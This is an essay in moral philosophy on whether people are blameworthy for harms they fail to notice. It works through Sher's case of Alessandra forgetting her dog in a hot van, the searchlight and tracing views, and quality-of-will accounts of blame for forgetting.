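# Blame for failing to notice harm: mere lapses and lack of moral concern

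## What it is to be blamed for something one did not notice

People harm one another deliberately, but also by forgetting, overlooking things and failing to think. Philosophers disagree about whether such failures are blameworthy when the person meant no harm and did not realise anything was wrong. For a long time, most work on moral responsibility dealt with free will and said little about what a person must know to be responsible. Interest in this question surged in the first two decades of this century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. Much of the discussion goes back to cases, and one case in particular, in George Sher's 2009 book *Who Knew? Responsibility Without Awareness*.

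Alessandra drives to her children's elementary school to pick them up, with the family's border collie, Bathsheba, in the back of the van as usual. The day is very hot, but the pick-up has never taken long, so Alessandra leaves the dog there and goes in. Inside, she learns that someone has misbehaved and that the school has handled both the punishment and the administrative response badly. Sorting this out takes several hours, during which she does not think of the dog. When she and the children return to the van, Bathsheba is unconscious from the heat.

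Nothing in the story indicates that Alessandra does not love her dog. As Benchimol (2012) explains in *The Significance of Unintentional Omission*, Sher thinks we can blame her without imagining that she is generally insensitive to animals. In one version of the case in Bernecker's (2018) *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, she loves the dog dearly and has been a model owner until that day. Her blameworthiness is harder for theories of blame to explain in this version than it would be if she were callous.

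It is unclear what she could be blamed for. She did not decide to let the dog suffer. She chose to leave Bathsheba in the van, but meant to be gone only a few minutes. She chose to stay and argue with the school, but she wasn't choosing that over going back, which never crossed her mind. That leaves only her failure to go back. Kimberly Ferzan, a criminal-law scholar who reviewed Sher's book for Jotwell in 2010, asks whether we are then blaming the woman's action, her character or her whole psychological make-up, and is still unsure after reading the book.

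### Moral blame and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of blaming a hurricane for wrecking a harbour and a cat for knocking over a vase, where we mean only that they caused the damage. Alessandra is plainly to blame in that sense. To blame someone morally is to hold them at fault in the way that makes resentment, indignation or guilt fitting. Resentment belongs to the one wronged, indignation to onlookers and guilt to the wrongdoer. A dog presumably cannot resent anything, so the possible fitting responses here are the children's indignation and Alessandra's own guilt. Randolph Clarke uses the notion in much this way in *Accounting for Failure*, and he distinguishes it from figuratively kicking oneself over a missed opportunity, which is self-blame but need not involve any moral fault.

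The word "fitting" matters because the feeling itself need not occur. Philosophers dispute whether blame is an emotion. R. Jay Wallace holds that to blame someone, one must actually feel something. Sher replies that we can blame a person we love, or Nero for the burning of Rome, without any such feeling. He takes blame to be a belief that someone acted badly, together with a desire that they had not. We don't need to settle this dispute to ask about Alessandra. If she feels guilty as she sits at the vet's, is she getting something right or making an understandable mistake?

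Calling an act wrong is different from blaming the person who did it. Kelly (2012), in *What Is an Excuse?*, gives the example of someone who steals because she is desperate for money to treat a sick child. She does wrong, but most people would still think her less to blame than a thief who steals for fun. Blame is also different from a judgment of character. Sher reads David Hume as holding that people are blameworthy only for what comes from a lasting vice, and Sher objects that we blame an honest person for the one lie she tells. We can also criticize people without blaming them, as when a professor writing a reference grades a young philosopher's prose as poor.

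Being to blame for a harm may also differ from having a duty to repair it. If Bathsheba had belonged to a neighbour, Alessandra would probably owe the vet's fee whether or not the neighbour was justified in being angry with her. Julie Tannenbaum, whose position Clarke discusses, accepts that people can acquire duties of repair for failures for which she thinks they are not to blame.

These judgments are easy to confuse, which makes the case look simpler than it is. Neal Tognazzini, reviewing *Who Knew?* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, worries that readers who say "yes, she is responsible" may be answering different questions. Another of Sher's characters, Julian, lets his mind wander to his girlfriend and pilots a ferry onto charted rocks. He is certainly responsible, but one reader may be thinking about whether he should keep his pilot's credentials, and another about whether this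 should affect their friendship with him. Julian might deserve to lose his credentials, which certify competence, even if nobody had grounds to resent him. So the common reaction to Alessandra is weaker evidence than Sher needs, at least until we know which question people had in mind.

### Lapses, excuses and exemptions

Alessandra's failure is an unwitting omission, which means that she fails to do something without realising it at the time. Bonicalzi and De Caro, in *Agency without Action*, contrast such cases with witting omissions, in which someone decides, more or less knowingly, not to interfere while something bad happens.

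The term leaves open why she failed. An owner who never thinks of the dog because the dog means nothing to him also omits unwittingly. A mere lapse is, more narrowly, a failure of attention, memory or judgment in someone whose concern for others is as it should be. The journalist Gene Weingarten had such lapses in mind in 2009 when he described cases of parents forgetting a baby in the back of a hot car as "failures of memory, not of love". The Association of American Universities' *Forgetfulness, Even Fatal Cases, Can Happen to Anyone, Study Shows* opens with his words and reports that about 496 children in the United States had died since 1998 because the person looking after them forgot they were in the car. Weingarten's phrase is a claim about what those parents were like, and it could be true of most of them and false of a few. In the version of Alessandra's case where she loves her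 dog, her failure is a mere lapse by stipulation.

An excuse clears a responsible agent of blame for one act, while an exemption means that someone can't be morally blamed for anything, as most people would say of a toddler. Nobody would exempt Alessandra, a competent adult who is ordinarily responsible for what she does. If she is not to blame for what happened this afternoon, she must have an excuse.

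*The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009) starts from two excuses that theorists widely accept: "I couldn't help it", and "I didn't know, and nobody could have expected me to". Alessandra has the first half of the second excuse, because the danger to the dog was not in her mind. But she had left Bathsheba in the van herself, she knew how hot it was, and nobody hid anything from her. People disagree about whether anyone could have expected her to remember.

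Kelly attributes another account of excuses to Wallace and to Peter Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" influenced much modern work on blame. On this account, an excuse works by showing that the act did not come from disregard or ill will, so a loving Alessandra would be excused. Kelly rejects the account because we also excuse, wholly or in part, people who did show disregard, such as a parent under strain who yells at a child. Her examples are evidence against the view that an excuse must always show the absence of ill will. They leave open whether showing that absence is enough to excuse someone, and the answer in Alessandra's case depends on whether it is.

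### The searchlight view

In the book, Sher argues against what he calls the searchlight view, on which a person's responsibility extends only as far as her awareness of what she is doing. Ferzan's review for Jotwell explains the image. A person's consciousness is a beam that lights up some features and likely consequences of her act, and she is not responsible for those it is too dim or too narrow to reach. Henry Sidgwick, Jean-Paul Sartre, Barbara Herman and Michael Zimmerman seem to hold this view, judging by Tognazzini's summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

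On this view, Alessandra is responsible only for what she is aware of. As she parks, she is aware of the dog and the heat and expects a wait of a few minutes, so she is responsible for leaving the dog for that long. In the school, she is aware of the children, the punishment and the staff, so she is responsible for how she treats them. She is never aware that she is leaving an animal to overheat, so she is not responsible for that. This reasoning does not depend on her love for the dog, so it would also excuse a callous owner who forgot.

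All this assumes a fairly strict notion of awareness. In one sense Alessandra knew the whole time where Bathsheba was, and if anyone in the school office had mentioned dogs, she would have run for the van. Bernecker points out that in much ordinary forgetting, the information is still in memory and the right cue would bring it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a split between philosophers who require a belief that is conscious at the time and those who accept a dormant one. The second group objects that the strict requirement excuses too many people, such as a babysitter who forgets what an infant is allergic to and feeds it to her. If dormant beliefs count, Alessandra may have been aware after all. Sher means conscious awareness, and this report uses "aware" in that sense from here on.

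One reason to hold the searchlight view is that harming someone knowingly seems worse than harming them unknowingly. A lack of awareness also usually excuses or mitigates, as King and Carruthers (2022) grant in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, although they deny that responsibility requires consciousness. Sher considers two further reasons. The first is that a person deciding what to do can reason only from what she has in mind, and she did not have the dog in mind. The second is that it seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. Ferzan, who opposes punishing negligence, argues that we control our forgetting only indirectly, by doing something beforehand to help us remember. The abstract of *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* presents the puzzle that people who leave dogs in hot cars appear to lack both awareness and control, yet many of them are responsible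 according to common sense.

Sher replies that the argument from deliberation confuses two standpoints. The person acting is limited to what she is conscious of, but the people who judge her afterwards are not, and neither is Alessandra herself when she looks back that evening. He replies to the argument from fairness that norms govern us all the time without our thinking of them. For example, people reason by rules of logic they are not attending to, and a decent person often does not even consider lying.

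The first reply seems better. It removes a reason for limiting responsibility to what was in the agent's mind, though it does not establish that what we find on looking back is a fault rather than bad luck with memory. The second reply shows that a norm can guide someone who is not conscious of it. But the norm failed to guide Alessandra, and showing that this failure was within her control takes a further argument.

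Sher's nine cases cannot by themselves settle whether the searchlight view is true. He recognises that they support only the claim that, if it is true, many of our ordinary judgments are badly mistaken. A determined defender of the view can accept that claim and give up the judgments.

### Tracing

Someone who thinks blame requires awareness can still blame many forgetful people by tracing, which means explaining blame for an unwitting wrong by an earlier blameworthy choice that led to it. A drunk driver may be unable to judge the road, but he was sober when he started drinking. As Benchimol formulates the principle, the person must be responsible for an earlier intentional act, that act must cause the later failure, the failure must have been reasonably foreseeable, and the earlier act alone determines how much blame there is. A man who knows that he forgets birthdays and sets no reminder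 fits well enough. Alessandra would fit too if her memory were notoriously bad, or if even five minutes in that heat were dangerous. But then, as Bernecker observes of a parallel case with a baby, we would be blaming her for relying on her memory rather than for forgetting. We will therefore assume from here on that a short wait would have done the dog no harm, that Alessandra's memory for important things had never failed her, and that she had no warning of the long delay, so that no earlier culpable choice explains the lapse.

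Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy argue that an act is blameworthy only if the person was aware of doing wrong at some point in its history, so they doubt nearly all blame for ignorance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many rival theories began as attempts to avoid that conclusion.

Anyone who still wants to blame Alessandra must connect her to what happened in the van through something other than a choice. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder find this connection in what a person cares about, and Sher finds it in the attitudes and traits that make her who she is. Is Alessandra to blame only if her forgetting shows that she cared too little about the dog, or is it enough that she should have remembered and could have?

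## The view that only a lack of concern makes inattention blameworthy

If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt for you, but you will not resent him in the same way. Strawson (1962) used this example in *Freedom and Resentment*. Because the pain is the same in both cases, it can't be what resentment responds to, and he concluded that resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes are "essentially reactions to the quality of others' wills towards us". The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that even a dog can tell being stumbled over from being kicked. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a study of Strawson's lecture, qualifies this remark by adding that the dog may only be registering whether to fight or run, whereas people care about where they stand with one another.

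Strawson counted indifference as a bad quality of will, alongside the wish to do harm. Someone who forgets you may well have been indifferent to you, even if they wished you no harm. So we can blame people for some unwitting omissions without tracing them to a choice or a moment of awareness. On the quality-of-will view, conduct is blameworthy only if it manifests ill will or too little moral concern, where moral concern means caring, for its own sake, about what matters morally, such as other people's welfare. This view can blame a callous owner who forgets his dog in the heat, although the searchlight view would clear him. It does not blame Alessandra, because she loves Bathsheba.

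### Good will, indifference and ill will

Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), explain concern as a kind of wanting. Their theory starts from intrinsic desires, in which a person wants something for its own sake and not as a means. Koi, in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, gives as examples wanting a loved one to be well and wanting one's football team to win. A person has complete good will if she wants the right or the good, "correctly conceptualized", for its own sake, and partial good will if she wants only some part of it. The stronger the desire, the more good will she has. Arpaly and Schroeder do not say what the right or the good is, because they want their psychology to fit any moral theory.

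Alessandra can meet the "correctly conceptualized" condition without thinking in moral terms. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn protects Jim from the slave-catchers while believing that he is wronging Jim's owner. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that Huck shows good will because he acts from a desire that people be treated with respect. He would not have shown good will if he had only wanted never to turn in a friend. As a reviewer of their book explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that desire would also have led him to shield a friend who was about to do something dreadful. Likewise, if Alessandra wants the dog not to suffer, and wants this for its own sake, she has at least some of the good will the situation calls for, even if she has no opinions about duties to animals.

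Moral indifference is a lack of good will. Arpaly, in *Quality of Will and (Some) Unusual Behavior*, restricts the term to agents who can conceive of what they fail to care about, which excludes babies and her cats. She admits that it is awkward to speak of degrees of indifference, but the theory requires them. Ill will is an attraction to what conflicts with the things a moral person cares about, as when someone does a thing precisely because it will cause suffering. A man who kills for money may have no ill will, but his indifference to his victim is enough for blame. Blame therefore does not require ill will, even though praise requires good will. This matters for forgetting, because hardly anyone forgets out of malice.

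A wrong act is blameworthy to the extent that it manifests indifference or ill will, and it may manifest much less of either than the agent has. A hired killer who leaves an email unanswered because he can't be bothered shows by that omission only the slight indifference that many decent people show on a bad day. Temptation matters for the same reason. Arpaly notes that it takes less indifference to do wrong to escape severe distress than to do it to get rich.

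It can be hard to settle, even in principle, how much lack of moral concern an act manifests. Arpaly and Schroeder compare a parent who leaves infants in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does so to watch a football match. Most of us judge the football fan more harshly, but the addict seems to want the drug far more than the children's safety, so the addict looks more blameworthy on their theory. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that habit and disproportionate cravings make the addict's desire look stronger than it is. Their reviewer doubts this, on the grounds that strong unsatisfied desires ordinarily feel like cravings.

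### Amina's unanswered email

Arpaly illustrates the view with a quarrel at work between two historians, Amina and Ophelia. Ophelia emails to ask whether Amina knows a good article about the excommunication of Uriel da Costa. Amina half remembers skimming one and gives herself a day or two to recall it. But she is absent-minded and busy that week, and she forgets the email. When they next meet, she apologises profusely for forgetting. Ophelia replies that Amina would have remembered if the email had come from someone famous. Gail, the department's administrator, tells Ophelia not to take it personally, because Amina also forgets emails from famous people and emails about her own tenure case, and she loses cheques made out to her.

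Everyone here agrees that Amina owed Ophelia a reply, if only to say that she couldn't remember the article. Ophelia and Gail disagree about a matter of fact, whether Amina's silence came from indifference. The lost cheques matter because they suggest that Amina is no better at remembering when her own interests are at stake. Ophelia assumes that Amina is to blame if she was indifferent, and Gail assumes that she is not to blame, or much less so, if she wasn't. Ophelia never says that forgetting is bad enough whatever the cause. Arpaly claims that both women already hold the quality-of-will view, though neither would put it that way.

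The example supports the view less than it seems to. Gail's evidence is that Amina forgets nearly everything, which could also excuse Amina by suggesting that remembering is unusually hard for her. Someone who thinks blame depends on what a person was able to do could therefore side with Gail, whatever Amina feels about Ophelia. Alessandra's case separates the two explanations, because she cares about the dog and her memory for important things has never failed her. Gail could defend Alessandra only by saying that she loves the dog, and it is much less clear that this would end the quarrel.

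Some evidence also suggests that people do not generally reason as Ophelia and Gail do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2019 study by Murray and colleagues suggests that when ordinary people hold someone responsible for forgetting, they consider mainly whether she had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less how much she cared. In 2017, Neil Levy and Matthew Talbert had proposed something closer to Arpaly's picture, that we see a bad outcome, wrongly infer that the forgetful person didn't care, and blame her for that. The 2019 results are evidence against their proposal. They are weaker evidence against the quality-of-will view itself, because that view is about when blame is fitting, and people may call someone responsible without meaning that resentment would be fitting.

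### How caring affects noticing

Ophelia's accusation makes sense only if caring about a person affects what one remembers about her. Most of us believe that it does, and Arpaly and Schroeder explain why with a theory of desire. On their theory, to desire intrinsically that something be so is for one's brain to treat its being so as a reward. This means that representing it as being so tends to set off the signals with which the brain's reward system drives learning. Aversion works the same way with punishment. In humans and many other animals, the reward system is the mesolimbic dopamine system, a network of cells that communicate using dopamine. Arpaly and Schroeder reject the views that a desire is essentially a push to act or a disposition to feel pleasure.

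On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, if Alessandra's reward system reliably registers a reward when she sees the dog Bathsheba jump happily out of the van, she intrinsically desires the dog's happiness, whatever she is feeling at the time. They concede that unconsciously responding to something as a reward "does not sound very much like" desiring it, but answer that we sometimes discover surprising facts about familiar things. As evidence, they cite people with Parkinson's disease, who lose their motivation to act as their dopamine system fails, and addicts, who can badly want a drug while expecting no pleasure from it. Koi finds the evidence robust but not conclusive.

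The reward system also influences attention and memory, so desires affect what we notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps thinking about it. Madan's *Motivated Cognition* reviews research in which reward and emotion affect every kind of mental processing, including which objects capture attention and which events people remember. If good will is an intrinsic desire, it should have such effects too. A person who wants her friend to be happy will tend to notice when the friend is upset and to think of her at the right times, without having to decide to.

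But the connection is only causal. Arpaly and Schroeder say that intrinsic desires "contingently but commonly" affect action, feeling and thought, which means they can sometimes fail to. Somebody can therefore want a thing as strongly as she should and still not think of it for an afternoon. She may even forget it because of something else she cares about. Alessandra spent those hours sorting out an injustice to schoolchildren, very likely because she cares about her own children, and that concern directed her attention. On this theory forgetting is evidence of indifference, sometimes strong evidence, but it never amounts to indifference by itself, since otherwise there could be no mere lapses.

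Resting the whole view of blame on this neuroscience would be a mistake. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that some intrinsic desires come from judgments about what would be best, not from the reward system. Even if that is true, Ophelia's complaint is just as intelligible, because it requires only that caring, whatever it consists in, normally makes people remember.

### Forgetting is not done for a reason

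Arpaly and Schroeder's definition of blameworthiness raises a more serious difficulty. In their book, a wrong act manifests indifference when the indifference "rationalizes" the act, which means roughly that it makes the act reasonable from the agent's own point of view. This works well for some omissions. *You Just Didn't Care Enough* (Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Torpe Touborg, Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023) describes a man called John who sees a child struggling in the sea. He believes he could easily save the child, but he dislikes exerting himself for anyone and decides to walk on. Given what John wants and what he doesn't care about, walking on makes sense.

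Nobody forgets a birthday because forgetting it seemed like a good idea, and deciding to ignore it would require remembering it. If blame requires that indifference rationalize what a person does, then even the most callous forgetter is blameless, and Ophelia's accusation is confused.

When Arpaly discusses Amina, she uses looser terms. She asks whether the failure to reply "stems from" a lack of good will, and she thinks that in such cases we often ask, "if he cared, would he still have done it?" Those questions are about causes, and they apply to forgetting too. But elsewhere in the same chapter she describes moral indifference as being unmoved by important things of which one is aware. Read strictly, this would clear everyone who forgets of indifference. The passage concerns people who cannot grasp concepts such as harm, so she may mean only that people have to be able to grasp what they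 are indifferent to. She also contrasts a spouse who fails to notice the dust at home with one who doesn't mind it, and says that the first shows no indifference by not cleaning. On her theory of desire, though, he might fail to see the dust because he doesn't care.

Defenders of the view disagree about whether an agent must know what she is doing to show a lack of concern. Talbert and Elizabeth Harman hold that an act expresses bad will only if the agent knows what she is doing and what will probably result. Angela Smith thinks that forgetting a friend's birthday can reveal inadequate concern, and so be blameworthy, even without this knowledge.

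Gunnar Björnsson sides with Smith. In *Explaining away epistemic skepticism about culpability*, he describes his account as similar to Arpaly and Schroeder's but broader, because it covers omissions and outcomes as well as actions. On his account, someone deserves moral blame for a thing if and only if it is morally bad and its normal explanation is that her quality of will fell below what morality can properly demand of her. Her quality of will is how well she cares about what is morally important, and caring about something involves being disposed to pay attention to relevant information and act on it. The word "normal" excludes flukes. If a colleague sabotages a detective's investigation because he thinks someone so incompetent doesn't deserve to succeed, the detective's incompetence helps to explain the failure, but the failure is not the detective's fault.

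Björnsson compares two people who do damage by opening a door. Vera sees a vase reflected in a window and admires it, but fails to work out that it is standing just outside, and she knocks it over with the door on her way out. Victor shoves a door open into a busy corridor without considering that someone might be behind it, and knocks a person unconscious. Neither was thinking of the danger. Björnsson says that Vera's mistake was plausibly just cognitive, so she is not morally to blame, although she might reproach herself as she would for a failure of skill. Victor plausibly failed to think of other people because he cared too little about the risks he imposes on them, and if so he is to blame. He would be more to blame if he had thought of them and shoved the door anyway, because that would take a greater lack of concern. Björnsson can therefore hold that causing harm knowingly is worse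 without making awareness a condition of blame.

Björnsson (2022), in *Due Regard*, argues for including people like Victor by means of a series of bystanders, developed from an idea of Arpaly's. Each of them could easily help someone in need, and none of them does:

1. One knows that it is wrong not to help, and doesn't care enough to do it.
2. One has a selfish moral code that tells her she needn't help.
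3. One sees that only she can help, but cares too little about morality to conclude that she should.
4. One has all the evidence in front of her and cares too little to draw the conclusions.
5. One misses signs that would have made anyone who cared look up and take in the situation.
6. One had no such signs.

Philosophers who think blame requires acting against one's own moral judgment can blame only the first bystander. Those who think it requires awareness of the facts that make the omission wrong can blame only the first three. Björnsson places the sharp line between the fifth and the sixth, and this seems right. The step from drawing no conclusions to not looking up seems small when the same lack of concern explains both. The series is a good argument that unawareness need not excuse, but it leaves out the person who cares and still misses the signs, so it can't show that blame requires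 a lack of concern.

### The forgotten birthday

Gunnemyr and Touborg state the causal idea most exactly. They start with the claim that you are to blame for something if, at some time, your poor quality of will caused or explained it, and they correct this in three steps. Suppose that Sally and Bob are making chili, and Sally, busy with her phone, leaves out some of the ingredients. The chili is still tasty, so there is no bad result to blame her for, but she is to blame for its being merely tasty when it could have been better. Blame therefore requires comparing what happened with a better alternative.

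Next, suppose that Suzy breaks an elderly couple's window in order to upset them, and the husband is so shocked that he has a fatal heart attack. If she never wanted anything like that and would have been horrified by it, she is to blame for the broken window but not for his death. The poor quality of will has to concern the very thing that we blame her for. Yet throwing a stone isn't bad in itself, and Suzy may have no bad attitude to stone-throwing as such. It is worse than not throwing because of what it does to the couple, and her attitude to that is what counts. The resulting definition is that you are blameworthy for X rather than X* if and only if there are some Y and Y* such that:

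1. X is worse than X*, at least partly because Y is worse than Y*; and
2. at some time, your poor quality of will in relation to Y as against Y* causes X rather than X*.

The second condition depends on what counts as causing. Gunnemyr and Touborg require an unbroken chain from the poor quality of will to the result. Each link is a set of circumstances that together guarantee the next, all of them needed to do so. Absences can be links, so a failure to think of something can be part of a chain. They also require that the poor quality of will make the result more secure. If the agent had cared as she should, less would have had to change to prevent the result, even if it would still have happened. Suppose Suzy breaks a window while Billy stands by to break it if she doesn't. If Suzy had cared as she should, only Billy would have had to behave better for the window to stay intact.

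Suppose your best friend turns forty. You have known the date for years, but you don't think of it all day, and she spends the evening waiting for you to call. X is your forgetting, X* is your remembering, Y is her feeling neglected, and Y* is her not feeling neglected. Forgetting is worse than remembering partly because of how it makes her feel, so the first condition holds whatever the other details of the case.

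In one version, you have cared too little about her for some time, and you think about her life only when she brings it up. On Wednesday a colleague passes round some birthday cake, but it doesn't remind you of her. Because you care too little on Wednesday, have a busy week and get no other reminder, you are guaranteed not to think of her the next day. If you had cared as much as a friend must, the cake would have reminded you. The second condition also holds, and you are to blame for forgetting, although you never decided to ignore her and were never aware that you were ignoring her.

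In the other version, the week looks the same from outside, but you care about her as a best friend should. You usually remember her birthday without prompting and have never missed it before. This time you are preoccupied with a deadline. Your quality of will towards her is never poor, so nothing could meet the second condition, and you are not to blame.

Gail's evidence supports the claim that Amina would have forgotten the email anyway, but it does not really establish that she cares about Ophelia. If so, on Gunnemyr and Touborg's definition Amina is not to blame for forgetting, even if she thinks little of Ophelia, because caring as much as she should would have made no difference. Ophelia might then be wrong to resent the unanswered email even if she is right about what Amina thinks of her.

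The comparison in the definition is with the minimum quality of will that morality requires, not with a saint's. This protects the view from the objection that Alessandra would have gone back if she had loved Bathsheba even more. Perhaps she would have, since an owner who can't go five minutes without thinking of her dog will never leave it in a van. But morality does not require such devotion, so lacking it is not a failing.

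This view leaves open how much concern is enough, and Björnsson notes in *Due Regard* that there are no "careometers" to measure it. He has also changed his mind about the question. He earlier attributed lapses like Vera's to a lack of skill and held that the forgetful person was not morally to blame. By 2022 he doubted that this was right for caring parents who forget a child in a hot car, since they do seem not to have been responsive enough on that occasion. He now suggests that people who take part in a practice must be responsive enough to do certain things in certain circumstances. For instance, a parent must be able to keep a child in mind on a distracting morning, and one who doesn't has fallen short, however reliable he is the rest of the time, though Björnsson leaves open how far short.

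If failing to respond on one afternoon counts as a poor quality of will, Alessandra may be to blame after all, and the view can accommodate the reactions that seemed to count against it. But the view originally treated a lack of concern as something further that might or might not explain an act of forgetting. If the failure to respond is already a failure of concern, we no longer need to look for that explanation, and the view barely disagrees with people who hold that a caring person can be to blame for a lapse. Arpaly and Schroeder can't give this answer, because on their theory Alessandra's desire for the dog's welfare does not weaken whenever she is thinking of something else, so their version of the view is the one that really disagrees with Sher.

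### "I forgot"

The strongest support for the view comes from how people react to the excuse "I forgot". Gunnemyr and Touborg borrow a case from Michael McKenna in which a parent whose daughter is injured and in hospital arranges a weekend of golf with colleagues without even considering a visit. If he tells her afterwards that he forgot, he will make things worse. She would rather have heard that his car had broken down. Yet when Amina tells Ophelia that she forgot, and Ophelia comes to believe Gail, it is a perfectly decent excuse.

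The quality-of-will view explains why "I forgot" helps Amina more than it helps the parent. Neither had the omission in mind, so unawareness can't be what excuses her. When someone says they forgot, the listener wants to know why. Amina forgot because she has a bad memory and had a heavy week. It's hard to think of any reason the parent forgot except that his daughter doesn't matter enough to him, so his excuse amounts to a confession. The view also explains why the excuse gets worse as the forgotten thing gets more important, since anyone who cared would have been more likely to remember it. And it explains why people whose excuse is badly received offer evidence that they care, or that they were forgetting everything that week, and why the hurt often eases if they are believed, although the failure itself hasn't changed.

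This one idea explains a lot, but learning that a friend does care may reduce our resentment without showing that no resentment was fitting. Gail may mean only that Amina deserves less anger than she is getting. Parents who forget a baby in a hot car are a harder case for the view. Few people who know them take their "I forgot" as a sign of indifference, yet many people think that such parents are right to feel guilty. Arpaly and Schroeder have to say that a parent who cared as he should is not to blame, however natural his guilt may be.

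## The view that absentmindedness can be blameworthy in itself

George Sher thinks that a loving dog owner's guilt can be correct as well as natural. On his view, Alessandra can be to blame for forgetting Bathsheba even if she cared about the dog as much as any owner should. He also denies that any earlier choice explains why she is to blame, so he needs another explanation.

Sher thinks that saying Alessandra should have remembered the animal makes the puzzle worse. He considers amending the searchlight view along these lines, so that people are responsible for what they should have been aware of as well as for what they were aware of. Tognazzini sets out the problem in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Alessandra had already broken one norm without noticing, by leaving an animal to overheat. The amendment adds a second norm that she broke without noticing, by failing to keep the animal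 in mind. If it was puzzling how anyone could be to blame for breaking a norm unawares, adding a second broken norm doesn't help. The amendment still doesn't identify a fact about Alessandra that makes the failure hers.

Sher's full condition supplies one. Suppose that someone does wrong voluntarily, and that nothing except her ignorance could stop us holding her responsible. If she knew the act was wrong, she is responsible for its wrongness. If she did not know, she is still responsible, provided that:

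1. she had evidence that it was wrong;
2. her failure to recognise this fell below a standard that applied to her; and
3. some combination of her constitutive traits, meaning the attitudes, dispositions and traits that together make her the person she is, caused the failure.

Sher admits that the result is "complicated and unlovely", but each part excludes people we would not want to blame. McChesney and Doucet (2019), in *Culpable Ignorance and Mental Disorders*, imagine Rosa, who sweetens a guest's tea from a sugar bowl into which an assassin has mixed arsenic overnight. She has no evidence that anything is wrong, and nobody tests their sugar before serving tea. They also mention a man who is negligent because he was just concussed in a car crash. He may have had plenty of evidence, but the blow to his head caused his failure. Someone who is negligent because he never considers risks does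 not have that defence.

### What she should have recognised

By Sher's standard, a person should have recognised whatever she could have recognised and needed to recognise to do her duty, whether or not most people would have noticed it. Alessandra could have noticed the date of the next fire drill on the office wall, but she didn't need to know it to do her duty. She did need to know that the dispute would last for hours, but she couldn't have known that when she parked. As the hours passed, she could have remembered the dog and needed to remember it to get it out, so by this standard she should have remembered.

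For Sher, whether someone could have recognised something depends on whether she would have done so if things had been slightly different, and on the physical mechanisms at work in her. He otherwise makes little allowance for individual differences. As Ferzan explains in Jotwell, he does not adjust the standard for the traits that make someone who she is, so a hasty person is not held to a lower standard for being hasty. But morality can't require the blind to see, so nobody falls short by missing what she was incapable of noticing.

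These two commitments are in tension. A trait has to hinder recognition enough to cause the failure, but not so much that the person could not have recognised what she missed. A small difference in how much it hinders her can therefore determine whether it excuses her or helps to make her responsible. Sher needs to explain where that line falls, and the same difficulty arises when a mental disorder impairs someone's attention.

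### What belongs to the self

Sher's account of which traits are constitutive depends on his view of what a responsible agent is. He holds that an agent includes whatever produces her consciousness and reasoning, and is not only a centre of consciousness and reasoning. On this view, the self consists of the bodily and mental states that together maintain a person's "characteristic patterns of conscious and rational activity".

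On Benchimol's account, we find these states by looking first at how someone usually thinks: what she notices, what strikes her as important, how she weighs her options and which feelings she tends to have. We then ask what explains these patterns. A man who always notices other people's clothes may be interested in fashion, or may believe that a suit makes the man, and that interest or belief is one of his constitutive traits. Sher's own examples include background beliefs, moral commitments, optimism and attitudes to risk.

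If the self were only what a person consciously thinks and chooses, no lapse could come from it, and we would return to the searchlight view. If the self included every process in her body, she might be responsible for far more than anyone supposes, including what she did because of a fever. Sher's intermediate view excludes from the self any states that merely happen inside her and do nothing to sustain her ordinary thinking. On this view, a constitutive trait need not be a vice.

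### Alessandra, Julian and Joliet

Alessandra easily meets the condition. Her evidence was that she had left the dog in the van herself, in great heat, and that hours were passing, so she could and should have remembered. Sher traces her forgetting to how much she cares about her children and to her habit of concentrating hard on the matter in front of her, both of which regularly shape how she deals with problems. Arpaly and Schroeder think her concern for her children helps explain how a caring owner could forget her dog, while Sher thinks it helps make the forgetting attributable to her.

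Julian, a ferry pilot, is forty minutes into a crossing he knows well, including its submerged rocks. Because the trip is so routine, he is thinking about the previous evening with his girlfriend, and by the time he notices where he is, it is too late to steer clear. He had evidence of the danger and could have attended to it, and a pilot who doesn't watch for rocks can't keep his passengers safe. The lapse presumably came from his feelings for his girlfriend combined with a habit of drifting off when the work is dull. If he has no such habit, it is less clear what in him caused the lapse.

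Joliet's is the hardest of the three cases. Alone at home and terrified of burglars, she hears a noise in the kitchen, takes her gun, creeps downstairs and shoots the intruder, who is her son, home early for the holidays. Her tendency to panic explains why she fired before finding out who was there, and is plausibly part of who she is. Unless she found out first, only luck could keep her from shooting an innocent person. But her only evidence that it might be her son was a noise in the kitchen around the holidays, and Sher has to say that this thin evidence was enough to require her to check. He also has to say that she was still able to check. If she was too frightened to think at all, she could not have recognised her mistake, and by Sher's own standard she did not fall short.

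None of the three parts of the condition mentions concern for others. Joliet loves her son, and Julian may care a great deal about his passengers. Both indifference and devotion to one's children can satisfy the requirement about constitutive traits. A callous owner, for example, may forget his dog because he is callous.

In his earlier book *In Praise of Blame*, Sher says that how much blame a good person deserves for acting badly depends only on how badly she acted. Alessandra and the callous owner left their dogs in the same heat for the same time. If the same rule applies to him, Sher's view implies that they are equally to blame for forgetting, which few people would accept. Sher can reply that people can also be to blame for their bad traits. The callous owner would then be to blame both for forgetting the dog and for not caring about it, and Alessandra only for forgetting, which would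 explain why we judge him more harshly. A defender of the quality-of-will view will ask whether Alessandra is really to blame for forgetting, or whether only the callousness deserves blame.

### Fairness and control

Blaming Alessandra for not going back can still seem to demand the impossible, since the thought never came to her. Sher again replies that the people who judge her can consider more than what was in her mind. She had the information, her memory was working, and one passing thought would have sent her outside.

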